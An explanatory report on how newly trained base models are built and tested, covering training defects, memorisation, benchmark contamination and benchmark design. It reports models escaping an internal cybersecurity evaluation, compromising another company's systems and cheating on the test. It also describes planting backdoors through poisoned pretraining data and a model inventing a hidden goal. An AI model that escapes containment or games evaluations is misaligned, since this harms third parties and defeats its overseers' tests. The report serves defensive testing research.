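# Testing Newly Trained Base Models Whose Risks Depend on Their Use

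## Base models and the ways they can be tested

A base model is a large neural network that has been pretrained to predict its data but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Most base models are language models. To pretrain a language model, a program gives the network the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. Chatbots and coding agents all start out as base models.

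Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network must have learned some working method of multiplication. Pretraining on trillions of words produces many such abilities, some useful and some dangerous. Developers don't choose them individually, so a large part of testing is finding out what they are.

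### From raw text to product

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete account of the process from start to finish. It documents six language models and comes with their data, their code and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, or weights.

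Pretraining data includes web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Developers clean more of it than they use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open family of models, lists a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens (words or pieces of words) and a training mix of 6 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes most of the computing power in the process, so the K2-Horizon team used small experiments to make its main choices beforehand.

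Mid-training followed, with the same prediction task on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The team increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. It also added records, already in chat format, of AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training as a normal stage for frontier models, the most capable of their time, but the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which proposes one, notes that the data often include text in the form of instructions. This makes it less clear what counts as a base model. *Olmo 3* counts mid-training as part of making the base model, so a model with that label may already have trained on many examples of an assistant at work. A tester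 who receives "the base model" should therefore ask which checkpoint it is.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, partly with examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and the training program adjusts the weights in favour of whatever succeeded. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. It merged the five sets of weights into one model, then fixed the remaining gaps it found with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. All this took 13.3 days. The team then worked on speed and ran the safety checks last.

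OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as mainly a way to "unlock" abilities that the base model already had. It reports that post-training InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the base model GPT-3, took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. The fine-tuning data for the largest K2-Horizon model come to about the same fraction, 330 billion tokens against 15.1 trillion. But that count leaves out reinforcement learning, which took 4.7 of the 13.3 days, so the 2022 conclusion deserves some caution today.

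One base model can also lead to several products. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, lists three lines of training that start from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. One is for explicit reasoning, another is for conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning directly, without fine-tuning on examples first.

### What a base model does with a request

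In a 2022 example from OpenAI, the request was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's continuation is a sensible prediction, since the request could easily come from a list of exercises.

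Newer base models also sometimes continue a request as text instead of answering it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked several for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, an overworked pre-med student. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, produced grading rules, with "partial credit for good ideas that might just work", as though the request were an exam question. Prompts that ended with the mark that closes a block of code often got no reply, and the researchers had to remove the mark before they could test coding. When they gave assistants an unfinished sentence to complete, the assistants sometimes commented on it or offered to elaborate instead.

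A base model can also give a correct answer within a poor reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with "Bush", then moves on to the governor of Florida and a deadline under a gambling law. A grader would mark the model down if they scored the whole reply, but not if they scored only the first word. Bad output is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks an ability.

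A base model's lack of instruction-following does not protect against misuse. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the report on a 120-billion-parameter base model, lists both instruction-following and refusal among the things a base model does not have. Anyone can easily make up for the first by writing the opening of a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, putting a request in the person's lines and letting the model continue with the assistant's. The result is a crude assistant that has not been trained to refuse anything. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 version of this technique that opened with fourteen sample conversations.

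### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when testers elicit its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that capability tests establish upper bounds on what a model can do and that propensity tests reveal its default behaviour.

The term "upper bounds" overstates what capability tests show. Testers try to approach a model's limit through elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools and training that bring out its full capability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, changing the settings that control how random the output is, fine-tuning on similar tasks, getting around refusals, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and calls on it repeatedly. The institute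 adds that it has a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated actor would get out of the same system. A capability result therefore shows the least a model can do, and a poor result may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

Refusals get in the way of testing a finished assistant's risks, so developers often keep a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A base model has no refusals to remove, but testers must still find a way to get it to answer. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that scores taken directly from base models did not reliably track results after post-training. Its alternative was to give each candidate the same short round of fine-tuning and compare the resulting models.

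Propensity is harder to apply to a base model, because the model's behaviour follows the text in front of it. Given the opening of a politician's speech, it continues as the politician. Even so, propensities may not belong only to the post-trained product. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. In one demonstration, researchers started the reasoning of the assistant Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal that it should not reveal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think it likely that the model drew it from AI characters in its pretraining text. The set-up is contrived, and they are unsure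 how complete their account is, but their argument is still reason enough to examine which characters a base model can simulate.

### Model, system and use

The model is the network with its weights. The system is everything someone builds around it, such as standing instructions, tools, memory, filters and monitoring. The use is the specific task people give the system, such as scoring recorded interviews. The use case is the broader field of application that the task belongs to, such as hiring.

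Testing the model alone can reveal a hazard, which is something with the potential to cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Those depend on who is using the model, for what, with which tools, and against which safeguards, meaning any measures in the model or around it that are meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same distinction between learning that a model can provide certain information and learning that the information helps a malicious person.

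*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's money, expertise, materials and staff to a ladder for climbing it, to which AI adds rungs. A state weapons programme may already have most of its ladder and a novice hardly any, so the same model creates a different risk depending on who uses it. Two results that CSIS reports show how much hazard and risk can differ. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. A written protocol removes only one of the obstacles to completing that work. However, the trial used models from mid-2025 and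 was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Quality control, evaluation and audit

In quality control, the developer's own engineers check whether a training run worked as intended and left no defects in the model. If they find a defect, they repair it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The K2 Team, for example, found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops. It collected looping passages from the models' output and added a brief training stage to suppress the looping.

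An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards. Developers, government institutes, universities and specialist firms run evaluations. The result may be a score, a comparison with human experts or a description of how something failed, but it does not establish whether the model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. *A Starter Guide For Evals*, by Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in such tests, compares evaluations to testing in a pandemic, which informs decisions but is not sufficient.

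In an audit, an independent party examines a developer's models, claims and practices against a stated standard and writes a report that outsiders can rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include both evaluation and verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An auditor may therefore rerun a test, read board minutes or interview staff. Their proposal is for developers that keep their weights private, and they expect only part of it to carry over to models with public weights.

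All these kinds of results can go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated activity.

### Before which deployment?

Developers often promise to test a model "before deployment", but the phrase is ambiguous because deployment may begin inside the company. Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, before or without public release. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it is only used internally. Harm can also occur during testing, before any deployment. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat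 on the evaluation.

Access through an interface is a different threshold because the model stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter outsiders' requests and the model's responses and watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications before they went live. A test at this point can be provisional. The AI Security Institute suggests repeating tests when the developer adds tools or opens the model to fine-tuning, or when outsiders discover new ways to draw out capabilities.

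Once a developer releases the weights, it loses those options. Anyone can copy the files, fine-tune them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People will also apply post-training methods that did not exist when the model was tested. The K2 Team released the weights of all six of its models together with checkpoints from every stage of training, so a user who dislikes what post-training did can start from an earlier checkpoint. Evidence that would justify a trial among staff may be far from enough to justify releasing the weights. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists how reversible a deployment is among the factors that affect when to test. Companies hold different reviews at each of these thresholds.

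### Unknown uses and many designs

People who test a base model do not know whether it will be used to summarise letters, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software. They also do not know who will use it or which tools it will have access to. The term "general-purpose" model, which each law defines in its own way, refers to this open range of uses. Nobody can test for every use, and testers who pick a few in advance have to justify their choice.

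Base models also differ in design. A dense network passes every token through all its main layers in full, while a mixture of experts passes each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. The largest K2-Horizon model is a mixture of experts and uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters on each token. Size is therefore a poor guide to ability. The K2 Team's 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts nearly matches its dense 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, although it uses only a seventh as many parameters on each token.

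Flow language models turn noise into text gradually, whereas most language models write one token at a time. *SwaFlow* (2026) applied the same instruction training to flow models and ordinary models of equal size. At 150 million parameters, the basic flow model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 36.2% to 39.8%, while the ordinary model's fell from 48.1% to 44.6%. At a billion parameters, the ordinary model's accuracy also rose slightly, so design alone does not explain the contrast, and all of these models are tiny by current standards. But a tester who had used the smallest ordinary model to predict how post-training would affect the flow model of the same size would have expected its accuracy to fall.

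## Finding defects in the training run and its data

Pretraining a large model takes months and can use hundreds of thousands of hours of chip time, so most developers can do only one full-length run. If something looks wrong, they can't repeat the run with one setting changed. *No Second Run* (2026), by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, describes in detail how one team worked under that limit. The team trained 801-30B-A3B on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token.

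Small trial runs are the obvious substitute, but they can be misleading. *K2-Horizon* compared three mixtures of training data on models of 1.5 billion parameters. The mixture with the most instruction-style text did best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks (standard tests), and the one with the most web text did worst, at 36.6. The K2 Team then used results from many small runs to predict scores at 31 billion parameters. The predicted order was the reverse, so the team chose the web-heavy mixture. This was risky because it relied on extrapolating to models about 20 times larger than any in the fit, and a team that trains only the predicted winner can't check how the other mixtures would have done.

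The 801 team used its pilot runs to expose faults, not to forecast scores. It stopped one pilot at 1 trillion tokens and a second, revised pilot at 3 trillion, then started the main run. Throughout, it looked for anomalies and traced them to their causes. AI agents did much of the searching through logs, code and data.

### Prediction loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It rises as the model gives less probability to the token that comes next. Developers track loss on the training text at every step and periodically measure it on held-out text, which they exclude from training so that the model can't do well by memorising it.

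In a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. The most visible faults are spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. *K2-Horizon* defines them by comparing each step with the recent past:

*z* = (current loss − recent median) ÷ (1.4826 × recent median deviation from that median)

The factor 1.4826 puts the deviation on the same scale as a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A spike begins when *z* rises above 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. By this definition, the 375-billion-parameter model had 154 spikes in the training that led to its final pretrained weights and another 222 in training that the team discarded.

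The team could discard those stretches because it saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Usually it resumed from the latest one, but 40 times it had to go back further. In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed the run from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again in nearly the same place several times. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The team deliberately allows such loops because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should look at the checkpoint.

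*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of loss spikes in large runs as an open problem. An older remedy is to skip the data thought to trigger them. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, met roughly 20 spikes, and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of text involved. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), which includes experiments on a 162-million-parameter model, reports that avoiding the examples that set off spikes did not remove the model's susceptibility to them.

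Spikes may do little lasting harm if the loss recovers by itself. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained a language model further on biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. All of those spikes passed without intervention, so the result doesn't cover cases like the one at step 199,555.

A training run can also have a real problem while its loss curve stays smooth. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro (academic questions) and about 15 on GSM8K (school mathematics), with no corresponding spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. An outside tester given only the bad checkpoint would have greatly underestimated the model.

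### Gradients and weights

At each step, training computes a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The gradient's norm measures its overall size. *K2-Horizon* found that a sudden rise in the norm gives little early warning of a spike. Higher norms were linked to higher odds of a spike only when they came in the ten steps before it, and the K2 Team suspects that this rise is already part of the spike. Norms from 11 to 100 steps before the spike added nothing measurable to the prediction.

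Norms are more useful for detecting slow faults, particularly when developers track them separately for each part of the network. The 801 team saw the gradient and weight norms of different parts of its model drift apart, so it changed which parts used which optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In a comparison that ended at about 600 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 45.60 with the AdamW optimizer throughout and 48.28 with the Muon optimizer for the experts and the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference could be chance.

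### Load between experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each expert layer chooses which experts process each token. If it keeps choosing the same ones, the others receive too little training signal and the overused ones become bottlenecks, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the loss, but a strong penalty can stop experts from specialising.

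MaxVio, a common measure of imbalance, is the load on the busiest expert divided by the average load, minus one. Zero means a perfectly even load. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that a MaxVio of 5.96 means the busiest expert handles almost seven times the average load.

In the first 801 pilot, MaxVio fell to low levels in every layer under a strong penalty, and the team worried that the penalty was balancing the experts too much. In the revised pilot, the overall figure looked normal, but layers 15 and 18 had developed large and persistent imbalances. An average over 48 layers can easily hide imbalances in two of them. If 46 layers had a MaxVio of 0.5 and two had 14, the average would be only about 1.1. The final layer's MaxVio was also high, but the team did not count that alone as a failure, since that layer's work is closely tied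 to producing the output.

Agents compared the history of these measurements with more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 fields of settings. They narrowed the cause down to a change in how the code computed the balancing penalty, which interacted badly with how the optimizer updated certain groups of parameters. The team made the penalty 100 times weaker, lowered the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and gave the routers a different optimizer. For the main run it also exempted some parameters from weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero, and balanced loads over each step's whole batch of text instead of small slices of it. A slice may consist mostly of computer code, and spreading each slice evenly would then send code to experts in other subjects.

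At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15 had a MaxVio of about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the revised pilot. This was a large improvement, but the team had changed several things at once and can't tell which of them helped. The evidence on whole-batch balancing is mixed. *EMO* (2026) reports that training a different mixture-of-experts model was unstable without it. In the 801 team's short comparison, benchmark scores were almost the same with whole-batch balancing (48.28) as without it (48.52), and the team chose to use it because the internal measurements were steadier.

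The imbalance in layer 15 later returned, climbing between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens while gains on benchmarks shrank. *No Second Run* suggests that such measurements could reveal problems before benchmark scores do, but one coincidence in one run is weak support for that. It also found that checkpoints from the later part of this period kept improving when the team lightly fine-tuned them before testing, so training may not have stalled.

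### Samples of the model's output

Engineers also read what the model writes. One odd reply from a base model proves little, so the 801 team looked for oddities that recurred and traced three of these to faults in the data.

- **Leaked credentials.** When the prompt was just the word "deepseek", a pilot model produced what looked like an API key, a password that programs use to access a service. It then repeated one block of configuration text until it reached the length limit. The source was a set of poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data.
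- **A fixed question template.** Asked for a dinner recommendation, the model switched to a multiple-choice question, "Does this sentence make sense?", and solved that instead. A public collection of questions and answers contained a large amount of synthetic text in this form, and the team's filters had let it through.
- **Endless near-identical problems.** After a marker for a new example, the model wrote one division problem after another, all with the same four-step solution. The team had generated some of its synthetic data with prompts that varied too little.

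In each case, agents wrote a detector for the pattern and ran it over all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then traced the suspect data back through more than 30 processing stages to the one that introduced the fault, and people approved or rejected the proposed repair. The team changed that stage and tested the model again, but it gives no figures for how often each pattern appeared before and after. The method also depends on someone first noticing the pattern.

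After 1 trillion tokens, the mean score over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the revised pilot and 56.83 in the main run. The scores are fairly comparable because each run had the same amount of training, but they don't show which repair mattered. Between runs the team changed the load balancing, the optimizer, the filters and the mixture of data. For the main run it also added new question-and-answer data, which could raise benchmark scores even if no defect had been fixed. To separate these effects, the team would have had to train more versions with one change each, which was the expense it was trying to avoid.

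### Memorised private data

A model can memorise a person's address without noticeably affecting its loss, and samples of its output will reveal the address only if a prompt happens to elicit it. Developers therefore test for memorisation directly. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google, measures the share of a model's outputs that match its training data. A separate tool then scans the matching outputs for personal information, and it found none for any Gemma 3 model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for Google's larger models.

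These results are reassuring about what that procedure extracted, but the models may have memorised more. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction tests cannot extract everything a model has memorised. Tests that always take the model's most likely next token miss a lot that repeated random sampling finds. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the procedure.

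Developers can also reduce memorisation of sensitive text before they train. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models that were identical except that one model in each pair was also trained on inserted passages, such as biographies and book extracts. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so a password that appeared once was safer in a larger collection. Models could also forget passages that they saw only early in training. *Hubble* therefore recommends diluting sensitive text in a larger collection and placing it early in training.

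### Leaked test questions

If benchmark questions get into the training data, which developers call contamination, the model may score well from memory. This can affect the training run as well as the published results, because teams use benchmark scores to choose between checkpoints.

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for wording that the training data shares with benchmarks. The K2 Team searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in benchmark questions, scored the overlap and deleted documents that matched closely. According to *K2-Horizon*, this removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, and about 85% of the matches came from two benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the others should check for contamination again.

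A search for shared wording misses paraphrases and translations, as the K2 Team acknowledges. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased questions escape such searches and still inflate scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed model releases from seven developers and found that every method they named relies on wording. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is a more recent exception, because its developers also compared texts by meaning. The 20,671 samples they removed from their post-training data were only about 0.09% of the total but matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks they checked.

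This affects how much to trust one of the 801 model's best results. After light fine-tuning, it scored 34.5% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while the next-best model with the same fine-tuning scored 12.0%. *No Second Run* calls leakage an unlikely explanation because the team had removed eight-token matches with SimpleQA. This filtering makes verbatim copies unlikely, but reworded questions could have survived.

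Testers without access to the training data have fewer options. *Excess Separability* describes one, a statistical test that checks whether a model assigns higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should show no systematic difference. The test can't detect questions that appeared in the training data individually or in paraphrase.

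### Planted data

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker could plant text that gives a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, and each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These were intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger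 phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained every configuration three times and measured how much less predictable the output became when they added the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Dilution, which helps against memorised passwords, therefore gave no protection here. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, and noted that the training loss did not show whether the model had learned a backdoor.

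Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a base model. It is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though their main experiments used a much larger share of planted text. The behaviour rarely appeared in the base models but emerged after fine-tuning, and ability tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal it at either stage.

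Planted text is also harder to search for than leaked test questions, because the developer has no list of what to look for. An outside tester may have only the finished weights. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors to see what such a tester could find, and no method reliably exposed all the backdoors. The most successful method tried thousands of candidate triggers and ranked them by effect, but the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. It was also unusually easy to get many of the altered models to answer requests they had been trained to refuse, which could alert a tester to tampering. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, so that clue isn't available before post-training.

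### What a clean record is evidence for

A clean quality-control record is good evidence that training worked as the engineers intended. Safety testers need this evidence because a damaged checkpoint can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it will be once the damage is repaired. But it is not evidence that the model is harmless. Loss falls whether a model gets better at predicting virology papers or recipes, and a model can have well-balanced experts and fluent output whatever it has learned. The mean score of the 801 model rose by nine points between the first pilot and the main run as the team repaired faults and improved the data. A developer that does this work well should expect dangerous abilities to improve too, and has to test for them separately.

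## Measuring what a base model can do

Most benchmarks grade a model's reply to a question. Since a base model may not reply at all, its score can greatly understate what it knows. In *No Second Run*, the 801 base model scored 68.4% on MMLU-Pro, while the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same architecture, scored 45.2%. After fine-tuning on the same data, they scored 80.0% and 77.4% respectively, which narrowed the gap from 23 points to less than 3. Most of Qwen's 32-point gain probably came from knowledge it already had, since the fine-tuning data came to only 6.33 billion tokens. Some of the gain may have come from new things it learned in fine-tuning or from changes in the test settings.

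### One question in three formats

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to put a multiple-choice question to a base model. An example of such a question is "What causes the tides?", with four possible answers that include "wind" and the correct one, "the gravity of the Moon and the Sun".

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the tester compares |
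|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question alone | The probability of each full answer |
| Multiple choice | The question and four answers labelled A to D | The probability of each letter |
| Hybrid | The question and four unlabelled answers | The probability of each full answer |

In the cloze format, the tester adds each answer to the prompt in turn and sums the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ℓ(answer) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer)

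The answer whose tokens have the highest total log-probability counts as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or write anything, but every extra token lowers the total, which favours short answers. If the total is −4 for "wind" and −7 for the correct answer, the model gets the question wrong. If the tester divides each total by the answer's length in characters, 4 and 35, the scores become −1.0 and −0.2, and the same model gets it right. Another correction is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question, so that common phrases gain no advantage.

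The multiple-choice format is harder for a weak model because the model has to compare the answers and match its choice to a letter. A model may have learned what causes the tides but still do no better than guessing because it gives all four letters about the same probability. *Olmo 3* notes that models trained with little computing power often score at chance on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

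Testers also choose whether to record accuracy or the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy is 1 if the correct answer is the most probable option and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, accuracy stays at 0. The probability of the correct answer captures that progress, but it ignores the other options, so it can also rise because the model assigns every option a higher probability.

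The prompt's format affects scores on written answers too. The 801 team tested the model on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, sometimes giving it the start of a function to continue and sometimes an instruction to write one, with or without solved examples. The best-scoring format changed during training. A tester who used only one format could mistake a change in how the model handles that format for a change in its programming ability.

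### Signal and noise

A benchmark helps to compare models only if the differences between their scores are large relative to random variation. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this as the ratio of signal to noise, where signal is the spread in scores between models trained with similar amounts of computing power, and noise is the variation in one model's score between checkpoints late in its training.

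signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of the late checkpoints' scores ÷ their mean

Suppose three models score 40, 45 and 50 on each of two benchmarks. On the first benchmark, the last five checkpoints of the middle model score 44, 45, 46, 45 and 45. The signal is the 10-point spread between the models divided by the mean score of 45, or 0.22. The noise is the standard deviation of the checkpoint scores, 0.71, divided by the same mean, or 0.016, so the ratio of signal to noise is about 14. On the second benchmark, the same checkpoints score 41, 49, 45, 42 and 48. The signal is unchanged but the noise is 0.079, so the ratio is about 2.8. Someone who tested only the checkpoint that scored 41 would think the middle model was about as weak as the worst one.

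Scores also vary between training runs that use different random starting weights or a different order of data. Measuring this variation directly requires repeating the run, which few developers can afford. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of a billion parameters each to see whether the variation between a run's late checkpoints could be used instead. Benchmarks that were noisy between runs were mostly also noisy between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can therefore estimate the noise from its late checkpoints.

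To test whether the ratio is useful, the researchers took models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they checked how often small models ranked two collections in the same order as models with a billion parameters did. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither signal nor noise did so alone. This figure may be somewhat too high because the researchers considered 20 other measures of spread and chose the one with the highest correlation. They report that many of the others gave similar results.

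The ratio can also help improve a benchmark. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen for their high ratios, improved the agreement between small and larger models by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected there by chance.

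Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte made a bigger difference. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of pairs that 150-million-parameter models ranked correctly from 68% to 95%. Models of that size can solve hardly any of the problems, but they differ measurably in how well they predict the solutions. Bits per byte did worse on the reading test SQuAD, where the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result from smaller models rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

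The Olmo 3 team built its tests on this work. It used bits per byte for experiments with models of up to a billion parameters and ordinary scores for decisions about the full-size models. To calculate the ratios, it tested the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models trained with similar computing power. It then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full question sets where it could, and removed some benchmarks entirely. For example, it removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one.

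The team kept CruxEval, a benchmark that asks a model to predict the input or output of a piece of code, but left it out of the coding average. It was noisy enough to distort that average, but it measures a relevant ability that the team considered unique. Safety testers have good reason to do the same with noisy tests, since an ability can matter even when the only test for it is poor.

A team that chooses benchmarks this way also risks tuning its model to the tests it has kept. The Olmo 3 team therefore set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on the model until its release.

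### Eight choices in setting up a test

Qian and colleagues compared different ways of running the same benchmarks. They used 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differed only in their training text. The researchers tested 11 checkpoints of each model and used 80 tasks in total.

They varied eight choices: the question format, the correction for answer length, whether to record accuracy or probability, the number of solved examples in the prompt, the number of prompt wordings, how to put scores on a common scale, how to average across tasks, and whether a model writes its most likely token each time or samples at random.

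Nobody knows the true ranking of such models, so the researchers judged each set-up by three properties they would expect of a good measurement. Monotonicity means scores rise as training proceeds. Non-randomness means the best model's final score is far above chance, relative to the noise between its late checkpoints. Ranking consistency means the models' order stays stable between checkpoints late in training.

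The choice of set-up could reverse a conclusion. Two plausible set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, disagreeing on 12 of the 15 pairs. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection came first in one and last in the other, so a developer could have picked or rejected the same training data depending on the set-up.

The researchers tested each choice by comparing pairs of set-ups that differed only in that choice. The table shows the share of comparisons each option won, averaged over the three properties. It also shows results for three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

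| Option | 2 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
| Single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

At both scales, several wordings worked better than one, and five solved examples worked better than none. Correcting for length by dividing by the number of characters helped slightly. It made little difference whether testers took the mean or the maximum over wordings, or whether they averaged over tasks or over categories of task. The best way to rescale scores depended on what the tester recorded.

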